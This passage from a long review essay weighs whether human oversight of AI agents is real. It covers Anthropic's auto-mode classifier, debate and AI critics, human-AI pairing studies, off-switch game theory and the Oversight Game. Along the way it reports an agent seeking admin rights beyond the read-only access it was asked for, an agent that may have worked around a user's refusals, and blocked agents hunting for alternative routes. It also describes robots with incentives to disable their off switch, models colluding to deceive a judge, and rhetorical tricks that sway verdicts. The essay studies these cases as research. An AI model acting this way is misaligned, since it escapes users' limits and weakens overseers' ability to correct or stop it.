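The model in the middle row passed all seven unrequested actions to the person, and people approved 46% of them. The classifier spared people eight prompts but did not make them better at refusing. This suggests that much of auto mode's advantage comes from blocking actions without asking a person.

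The advance rules did worst because people mostly put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was about to act, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up.

For some of these actions, a person's approval can fairly be treated as authorisation. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, for example. But people also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had said before the task that the assistant should never take a particular action, and then had to decide on it during the day. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

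People in all three groups said they felt highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups, so that feeling is apparently poor evidence of actual control.

Yan's participants stopped about 60% of unrequested actions when they decided on every action, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The two numbers measure different things, since Yan's study involved actions like buying travel insurance and Anthropic's involved commands like wiping a disk. But the prompts also differed. Yan's were in plain language, there were only 18, and more than a third concerned something the user hadn't requested, while Anthropic's testers were looking for one bad command among many good ones. Clearer and rarer prompts might therefore help a lot, but testing this would require an experiment with the same commands in both formats.

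### Who controls the classifier

Anthropic takes its results to show that an agent can have more autonomy and do less harm. Most users don't want an agent to destroy their data, so a check that stops most destructive commands gives them more of what they want than prompts they click through. In an example from the company's own offices, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the attempt, much as an F-16 can automatically pull up to avoid a crash.

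The opposing view is that a second machine has replaced the person, and that this should not be called human control. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop". Yan notes that an automated gate makes decisions the user never specified. Salerno and colleagues cite a review of five commercial agents that found users often have to choose between burdensome approvals and automated decisions that offer them little transparency or control.

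Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, which covers how to work out what an action really does and how to tell whether the user has agreed to it. Users can edit three other parts: which places the agent may trust, what to block, and which exceptions to allow. Anthropic supplies more than 20 blocking rules as a starting point, and many users will presumably never change them. An employer can impose auto mode on its staff or turn it off for everyone.

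Auto mode also ignores user-written rules that in practice let the agent run almost anything, because they would let dangerous commands bypass the classifier. By June 2026, nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had created such a rule. The rules apply again if the user switches to another mode.

A typical user probably gains control over whether an unwanted destructive command runs, but control over what counts as unwanted moves partly to Anthropic, which can change the classifier at any time. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked an earlier version, Anthropic changed the classifier, and the share of Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The user benefits from such a change without making it, and may not know about it.

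The user may also understand less of what is going on. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) sets out four components of effective oversight of agents, which the Social Science Research Council summarises as knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing enough of what it does, having meaningful control over it, and stepping in before a failure becomes serious. Auto mode is strong on the last, because it checks a command before the command runs. It is weaker on letting users see what the agent does, since a permission prompt puts the command in front of them even if they only skim it. One developer who spoke to Salerno and colleagues found individual permission messages easy to understand but, with permissions bypassed, was no longer sure what the agent was doing.

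The classifier's mistakes also bear on whether it follows human reasons. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Auto mode doesn't prompt the user to clarify, although the user knows best what they meant.

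How much this matters depends on what auto mode replaces. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks turned off, and for those users auto mode adds a safeguard. For someone who reads every command, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The case for the first claim is therefore good for the average user but poor for the most careful users.

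None of this counts against the second claim. The classifier took over a task that people were doing badly, rather than helping them read commands faster or stay alert for longer. This is what one would expect if better prompts can help only to a limited extent. People may still be useful elsewhere. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several earlier systems in which agents did better with a person involved than alone. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes that people oversee the terms on which they delegate a task, and change them as the work goes on, instead of approving individual actions.

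Even when a user refuses a request, it can be unclear what the agent may still do. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about turning down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Eventually the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it had respected the refusals or found a way around them. Auto mode has a similar problem, because a blocked agent looks for another way to do the task. That is useful if the user objected only to the command, but not if they objected to its purpose. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify which they mean, for example by distinguishing "you may not read my password file" from "do nothing that needs my password".

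## Whether AI assistance lets people oversee more capable machines

Anthropic's classifier makes most of the decisions about risky commands for the user. An AI could instead help the user decide, for example by explaining what a command would do or arguing against approving it. This is the best reason to doubt a pessimistic reading of the second claim. If such help improves as fast as the machines do, people may be able to oversee more capable machines even if their own attention, speed and understanding do not improve.

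Companies train AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, so raters who can't spot a bad answer may reward it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes scalable oversight as the search for training methods that use advances in AI to help people give accurate feedback to systems more capable than they are.

Most experiments on scalable oversight ask people to judge finished answers rather than stop an agent while it works. A judge can spend an hour on an answer, but someone supervising an agent may have only seconds to intervene. Even complete success in these experiments would therefore do more to overcome the limits of people's understanding than the limits of their speed.

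### AI critics

The simplest method is to have one AI look for mistakes in another's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a team at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to review computer code:

1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote, inserts a subtle bug and describes it as if they had found it in a review.
2. The critic writes several reviews of the altered program.
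3. The contractor, who knows where the bug is, rates each review on whether it catches the bug, misses other serious problems or invents false ones.
4. Training on these ratings makes the critic more likely to write reviews like the best ones.

Planting the bug gives the contractor a known mistake to judge the reviews against. Without it, they might not notice what a review had missed.

The human reviewers in the tests had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. Contractors then compared the reviews without knowing who had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own.

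McAleese and colleagues also gave some reviewers the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. These reviewers wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. They caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but included fewer invented ones.

This is a real improvement in oversight on realistic work. The critic was better than the reviewers at finding bugs, but the reviewers could still read the code, run it and check whether a reported bug existed. They seem to have helped mainly by removing false alarms. They added their own comments less often, so they probably didn't catch a bug that the critic missed, much as Anthropic's testers caught few of the commands that its classifier let through.

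### Debate before a human judge

A person may not be able to check a critique either. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way around this problem. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question over several rounds, each replying to the other's earlier points, and a human judge then picks an answer. The researchers hoped that a false claim would be hard to defend against an equally capable opponent, so the judge would only have to follow the argument.

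Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The adviser argues for the wrong answer about half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the best early result for debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The AI debaters had the full text, and a software tool marked which of their quotations were genuine.

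Later experiments used harder material. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted mainstream views on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true after hearing from GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

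| Experiment | The AI's advantage over the judge | Right before help | Right after one adviser | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | It could read the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | It had reference sources and broader knowledge | 61% (adviser), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | It knew far more about the subject | 51% (adviser), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

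Debate did better than a single adviser each time. In the COVID-19 study, only 49% of people who started with the right answer still had it at the end when a single adviser argued for the wrong one.

But the judges' final accuracy was much lower in the two later experiments, where the AI's advantage was closer to the one that matters for oversight. The questions were also different, so the size of that advantage may not explain the whole drop. Carro and colleagues' result is also weaker than its 16-point gain suggests. Random guessing would get half of their questions right, and people in the debate group started below that. A debate that only confused them into guessing at random would therefore have raised their score by about nine points.

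Five commercial AI models, all weaker than the debaters, got between 85% and 93% of the same questions right with no debate. Someone who believed one of those models would have done far better than the human judges. But a person can't rely on a model's answers if the purpose of the exercise is to find out whether an AI is telling the truth.

Combining several people's judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judges' votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

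Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine kinds of task, with weaker AI models standing in for human judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine. They clearly did better than judges working alone only when the debaters could read a text the judges could not. On mathematics, logic and science questions where judges and debaters had the same information, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate. This suggests much of the benefit in the science fiction experiment came from debaters quoting what the judges hadn't read. It is less clear that debate helps a weak reasoner follow a stronger one.

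AI judges may be poor substitutes for people, however. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but most of the other models showed no clear gain, and one small model got much worse.

### Splitting a task into parts a person can check

The third method avoids asking a person to judge the whole of a difficult answer:

1. An AI breaks its answer into parts, each small enough for a person to check, so that the answer is right if every part is right.
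2. The person checks some or all of the parts, possibly with another AI's help in choosing them.
3. If a part fails, the person rejects the answer or sends it back.

If one step in a 100-step calculation is wrong and a second AI points to it, a person needs to check only that step. Khan and colleagues note that in Irving's original version of debate, the judge similarly had to rule on only one small part to settle the whole argument.

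*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a related idea to a person deciding whether to accept one AI's answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If a false claim passes any one check 30% of the time, it passes five independent checks only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). But if the person misunderstands the subject in the same way each time, the checks are not independent, and the other four add little.

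There is less direct evidence for this method than for debate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites earlier work in mathematics in which training on feedback about each step could beat training on feedback about final answers alone. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the stepwise procedure, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The gain is encouraging because the weakest judges need the most help, but the judges, like the advisers, were AI models.

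Some mistakes aren't in any single part. Each assumption in a business plan may be reasonable, for example, while the chance that all of them hold is tiny. Other arguments, known as "obfuscated arguments", are so long and tangled that even an honest opponent who knows the conclusion is false can't find the faulty step. Theorists are trying to design rules that cope with such problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a form of debate with mathematical guarantees for the worst case. Such guarantees still depend on assumptions about the judge, and only experiments can establish how reliably tired or inexpert people make the small checks.

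### Why pairs often do worse than the better partner

There are far more experiments on people who use AI advice than on scalable oversight. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of the experiments on AI advice, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together.

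Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on which partner was better. The pair beat both partners when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

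In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine. They illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
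|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Some simple algebra shows why this gets harder as the machine improves. For a yes-or-no question, let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the person overrules, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrules. Then:

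accuracy together = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The pair beats the AI only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the AI is right 73% of the time, the person must be more than 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. This ratio must exceed 19 when the AI is 95% accurate, and 99 when it is 99% accurate. With a 99% accurate AI, a person who overrules just 1% of its right answers must catch 99% of its mistakes to break even.

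This calculation, like an average accuracy score, treats all mistakes as equally bad. An overseer who spoils a few harmless answers but prevents one disaster may be well worth having, even though the overseer and machine together score worse than the machine alone.

The type of task mattered too. Pairs showed a loss when they chose between fixed options (−0.27) but tended to show a gain when they created something, such as text or an image (0.19). The gain came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two types of task probably isn't. Creative work often combines coming up with ideas, which people are good at, with routine filling-in, which AI does well, so each partner can do a different part. Approving or refusing an agent's action is a choice between fixed options, the type of task on which pairs showed a loss.

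The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers far more experiments and shows no improvement. Human-AI pairs still do better than people alone (0.53, from 1,955 results) and worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35, from the 171 results that allow the comparison). One exception is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and people probably have less to add to the much stronger models of late 2026.

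Better training might improve the average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people received both this feedback and the AI's explanations, pairs tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI alone (0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero). Pairs given explanations without feedback clearly did worse than the better partner alone (−0.31). No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

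People probably need to see when explanations were wrong before they can learn how far to trust them. Employers could arrange this for familiar work, for instance by planting errors and revealing them afterwards. This is much harder when the machine does work that nobody can check, because nobody has the correct answers.

### What happens as the gap in ability grows

Scalable oversight has to keep working as machines improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how fast it would fail. They had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini", and measured how each side's results changed with its model's general ability.

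They measured ability in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 games out of 11. General ability came from a public ranking of chatbots, and each game had its own separate scores. A lead in general ability can therefore be worth more in one game than in another. These are their estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability:

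| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four rates fall further as the gap widens.

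The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It can help a great deal in games that favour the Guard, because each step up in strength is small. But every check has to succeed, and four checks that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

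These figures are rough because they come from extending fitted lines. In the actual backdoor games, even the strongest Houdinis did not clearly beat the weakest Guards more than half the time. The games were also simple, and all the players were AI models. One debate result was hopeful, as more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. A model trained specially for oversight might therefore keep up with a stronger one for some time. A person at the start of the chain would not improve in the same way, and would depend on each later link without being able to check it.

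### Better results without a better overseer

All of this evidence is consistent both with people overseeing the AI and with people simply deferring to it. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of scans correctly alone and 90% with an AI's help. If the doctor agrees with the AI whether it is right or wrong, the pair still does better than the doctor alone, but the doctor catches none of the mistakes in the remaining 10% and so isn't overseeing anything.

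To separate the two, researchers have to measure whether people accept an AI's answer less often when it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues did this with AI judges by letting an adviser choose which answer to defend. The judges were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen correctly or not. When a second AI argued the other side, the judges became much better at rejecting wrong choices, but they also rejected some right ones. This is evidence that debate can improve oversight itself.

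Another test is whether people can tell when they might be wrong. In the science fiction experiment, judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 94% of the time, so they had a fairly good idea of when they might be wrong. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges who were at least 75% confident were right only 74% of the time, so they had some idea of their own reliability, but a less accurate one.

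Defenders of scalable oversight reply that judging an answer can be much easier than producing it. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed sudoku in a minute, even one they could not have solved. If oversight is like this, people can oversee machines more capable than themselves. This reasoning is good when there is something definite to check, such as the bugs CriticGPT reported. Otherwise, the person has to rely on arguments, and oversight works only if honest help persuades them more than misleading help does.

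Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending true answers than false ones. When judges heard from only one adviser, greater persuasiveness made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues also found that the truth was easier to argue for, but this advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill, except in tasks where the judge could not see the source text. Both teams warn that the models may have been unusually bad at lying because companies had trained them to be honest.

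In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the condition more directly. They asked 369 people to each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story, and paid them a bonus for picking the real culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so an average piece of rhetoric would probably have less effect.

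An honest debater could use the same tricks, so this doesn't show that lies beat the truth. But training rewards winning, so if tricks win, debaters will learn them, and the verdict will depend more on style and less on who is right. Debate also depends on the two AIs opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues point out that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Teammates or tools

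In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) trace supervisors' lapses of awareness and misplaced trust partly to the idea of supervision itself. Supervision also gives the person a fixed share of the work, which may no longer make sense when circumstances change. They propose treating control as something people and machines produce together, as a team. Modern AI models make this more practical because people can instruct and question them in ordinary language throughout the job.

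According to Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Shneiderman wants designers to stop portraying computers as "intelligent autonomous teammates" and to describe them as powerful tools, or "supertools". He worries that treating a machine as a teammate makes it less clear who is responsible for what it does, and that people may lose control of it. Tong traces the dispute to the 1960s, when J.C.R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart imagined it as a way to extend a person's own abilities.

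Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, try to answer Shneiderman's objection by keeping the team but insisting that a person leads it and has the final say. This meets much of the objection, but the person is again a supervisor who has to know when to overrule a more capable AI.

Teamwork could still help if it keeps people involved enough to notice problems, but there is little evidence so far that it does. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Pairs in those experiments tended to do better than either partner alone, but the result could easily be due to chance. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, people discussed a debate with two AI models, each defending one side. Their accuracy rose from 54% before the discussion to 57% after it, which could also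 be due to chance.

The proposal also makes it harder to say who is in control. A surgical team can control an operation even though no member does every task, partly because members can ask each other why they did something and judge the answer. An AI teammate can also answer, but when its answer draws on far more knowledge than the person asking has, that person may be unable to judge it.

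## Mathematical models of when a machine should act alone or ask

People who can't judge an AI teammate's answer may add little by approving it and may do harm by rejecting it. Researchers have modeled this problem mathematically. They put numbers on how often the machine is right, how well a person judges its answers and how bad each mistake would be, then calculate when the machine should act alone and when it should ask. The models simplify a great deal, but they make it easier to see what the two claims require.

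### The off-switch game

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a machine would let people switch it off.

In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action and has three choices:

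- Act at once, bypassing the person. The person gets the value of the action, which may be good or bad.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the person knows which case it is and allows the action only if it is good, waiting is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10), so the robot does better by waiting.

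Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person overseeing a robot is perfectly rational, the robot never gains by disabling its off switch, and it loses by doing so if it thinks its planned action could be either good or bad.

With a fallible person, the answer depends on how unsure the robot is. A robot that is certain an action is good has nothing to learn from the person, who can only block it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. When the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they show that:

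gain from waiting = *σ*² × responsiveness − |*μ*| × chance of a correction

Responsiveness is how much the person's probability of allowing the action rises as the action becomes more valuable to them. Someone who decides by tossing a coin has a responsiveness of zero, so the robot can't gain by waiting for their decision, however unsure the robot is. A correction is a decision by the person that goes against the robot's best guess.

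Designers could make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, which would strengthen its reason to wait. But it would then choose worse actions, and this loss grows with the number of available actions.

The person in this game keeps the off switch only because the robot expects to benefit from their judgement. This is weaker control than a switch the robot can't disable would give, since the person could lose it if the robot became more confident or trusted their judgement less.

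*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may have reason to disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if each of them sees only part of the situation. For example, a coding agent may know from reading a script that it deletes only temporary files, while a sensible user who sees only an alarming command would refuse permission. The agent would then serve the user better by not asking. This seems the most serious problem for capable agents, which often have information that their users lack.

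Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another way to learn what the person wants might disable the off switch, learn, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Carey that a robot with wrong beliefs about a person's values or rationality may keep resisting correction. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that the original paper worked out the robot's best choice only under unrealistic assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model but also concludes that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

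### Obeying people who make mistakes

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied orders instead of an off switch. In their model, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses each order as evidence of what the person wants, then takes the action that is best according to its estimate. It defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and "autonomy advantage" as how much more value the robot produces, on average, than it would by following the order.

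A robot can gain an autonomy advantage only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot will always obey a person only if that person never gives a wrong order. Otherwise, it eventually learns to disobey exactly when the order is wrong. Its advantage is larger in the long run with people who make more mistakes, but it learns more slowly from them because their orders are less reliable evidence of what they want.

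These results assume that the robot has the right model of what people can want. Suppose a driver keeps telling the car to take the coast road for the view, but the car's software considers only time and fuel. The coast road takes more of both, so the car treats the orders as mistakes and takes the motorway. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about could do worse than one that simply obeyed. A robot whose model also included things the person didn't care about did better than the obedient one, and it disobeyed less than a robot with the correct model.

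They suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether each one, taken by itself, makes sense under its model. If many don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

If control means obedience, the result is a strict trade-off, because the robot can add value only by following fewer orders. On the tracking view, the person may keep control, because a robot with a good model would behave differently if the person wanted something else. But the autonomy advantage measures how well off the person ends up, not how much control they have. A friend who cancels someone's foolish bet may leave them better off without giving them more control over their money.

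### When human review pays

A simpler model covers the common case in which a person approves or blocks each action. An action is good with probability *p*, in which case it gains *g*. Otherwise it is bad and loses *L*. The reviewer blocks a share *h* of the bad actions and, by mistake, a share *f* of the good ones. A blocked action is worth 0, and each review subtracts *c* from the payoff.

value without review = *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L*

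value with review = *p*(1 − *f*)*g* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*L* − *c*

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that review pays when

(1 − *p*)*hL* > *pfg* + *c*

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents. The right side is the good work they block plus the cost of their time. If review is free, this is the same comparison Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make between waiting and acting at once, for an action with only two possible values.

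Suppose good actions gain 10, bad ones lose 10, review is free, and the reviewer makes the wrong decision at the same rate *e* for good and bad actions. Then *h* = 1 − *e* and *f* = *e*, and the condition simplifies to

*e* < 1 − *p*

The reviewer must make mistakes less often than the machine does. If the machine is right 60% of the time, the reviewer must err less than 40% of the time, and if the machine is right 90% of the time, less than 10%. The table shows the average value of an action with and without a reviewer who errs 20% of the time.

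| Machine is right | Acting alone | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 2 | 4 |
| 80% of the time | 6 | 6 |
| 90% of the time | 8 | 7 |

This makes the second claim more precise. Better interfaces and training can raise *h* and lower *f* and *c*. If they halve this reviewer's error rate to 10%, review becomes worthwhile for any machine that is right less than 90% of the time. But a reviewer who still makes mistakes will block more value than they save once the machine is accurate enough, unless the machine's mistakes also become more harmful.

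The 90% row also bears on the first claim. Suppose the person wants good actions to run and bad ones not to. That happens in 90% of cases when the machine acts alone, but in only 80% when the reviewer decides. If control means getting the results one intends, removing the review appears to increase it. But the person can then no longer stop any particular action, which would matter if the machine got worse or they changed their mind about what counts as good.

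When an agent might delete a database, a bad command can lose far more than a good one gains, so a model with equal gains and losses describes it poorly. Suppose a good command gains 10, a bad one loses 1,000, and the agent is right 99% of the time. Suppose also that the reviewer blocks 3% of good commands and 13.6% of bad ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the planted bad command.

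| Choice | Average value per command |
|---|---|
| Run every command | −0.10 |
| Let the reviewer decide | 0.96, minus the cost of a review |
| Run nothing | 0 |

This reviewer misses about six in seven bad commands but is still worth having if each review costs less than 0.96. The case for keeping even weak human reviewers therefore depends on rare, very harmful mistakes.

The last row matters too. If a bad command lost 10,000 instead of 1,000, review would still be better than no review (−77 instead of −90, before subtracting anything for the review itself), but running no commands would be better still. Someone who defends a risky machine because human review makes it safer may be overlooking the option of not using it. If a reviewer blocks good and bad actions equally often, either running everything or running nothing will always do at least as well as using the reviewer.

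*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models what share of an agent's actions to leave unreviewed when mistakes can spread from one unreviewed action to the next. If the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best share to leave unreviewed is 78%. This falls to 8% if the harm is 80% of the cost, and to zero if the harm is greater than the cost. The exact shares depend on how fast mistakes spread. The model counts only the harm from unreviewed actions, so it overestimates the benefit of review when reviewers miss many mistakes.

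An agent can also ask for information instead of permission. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) models a robot that has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or first ask a person. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, it should ask, because the expected loss is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. Raising the diagnosis's accuracy to 80% lowers the expected loss to 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting, so the robot should then act.

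The robot should switch from asking to acting when its diagnosis is right about 59% of the time. If the penalty for asking doubles from 3 to 6, it should switch at 24%, and if the penalty rises to 10, it should never ask. A machine that asks equally often whether its user is free or busy is therefore asking too often or too rarely in at least one case.

Real agents don't reliably follow such rules. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested AI models on 156 scenarios and found that every model was less likely to stop and ask the user while carrying out a task than to say, when judging a proposed action, that it needed the user's approval. A model's answers about when it should ask are therefore weak evidence that it will actually ask.

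### The Oversight Game

The models so far mostly treat the person's behaviour as fixed. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the person and the agent adapt to each other. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" (go ahead with its planned action) or "ask", and the person simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
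| **Agent asks** | The action goes ahead | The person can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The person can intervene only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent work in which forcing an agent to stop is impossible or too expensive.

They prove that, under two conditions, an agent that benefits from playing instead of asking can't make the person worse off by doing so:

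- **Potential game:** there is a shared score that changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes what they do.
- **Ask-burden:** the person's value consists of the shared score plus a remainder that depends on the agent's behaviour. This remainder must not fall when the agent stops asking.

The proof is short. When the agent switches from asking to playing, the shared score changes by exactly as much as the agent's own value does. The change in the person's value is therefore:

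change for the person = change for the agent + change in the remainder

Since the remainder can't fall, if the agent gains, the person gains at least as much.

In a potential game, the ask-burden condition is equivalent to saying that the person benefits at least as much as the agent when the agent stops asking. Someone who fears that an agent will gain from autonomy at people's expense denies this, so assuming the condition comes very close to assuming what is in dispute.

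Overman and Bayati give two situations in which the conditions hold. In the first, which they acknowledge makes the theorem straightforward, the agent and the person have identical rewards, so whatever raises the agent's value raises the person's too. In the second, the person can intervene only by shutting the agent down, and the outcome of each action must be worth at least as much to the person as to the agent.

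That last requirement rules out the most worrying case, in which the agent gains by not asking and the user loses. Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 to an agent, but the job deletes files the user needs, so it is worth −10 to the user. If the agent asked, the user would shut it down half the time, and answering the question is worth −1 to the user. By not asking, the agent gains 5 on average. The user loses 5 on average but saves 1 by not having to answer, for a net loss of 4.

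Overman and Bayati answer that the conditions don't have to hold naturally, because they are specifications for a designer to meet. That is reasonable, since a designer who can train an agent to share the user's interests would like to know what follows. But the training is then the hard part, and the theorem assumes it has succeeded.

Even if the agent's and the person's interests almost match at each step, the person's loss over a long task isn't guaranteed to be small. Overman and Bayati prove that if the two rewards each differ from a shared reward by at most *κ* per step, the person's loss is at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight of each step relative to the one before it. With *γ* = 0.99, the limit is 400*κ*, though this is a worst case.

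Overman and Bayati also trained pairs of language models to play the game in situations such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and only 3.9% of safe ones. This is encouraging evidence that an agent can learn to ask selectively. But a language model played the person, both models received the same reward, and oversight at a risky step always prevented harm (*h* = 100% in the review inequality).

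Even where the theorem holds, it concerns the person's welfare, not their control. An agent that always plays leaves the person unable to stop anything, and this is consistent with the theorem as long as the person is no worse off. The theorem therefore supports the view that more autonomy can be harmless, but not the first claim, which is about control.

### Measuring the human share

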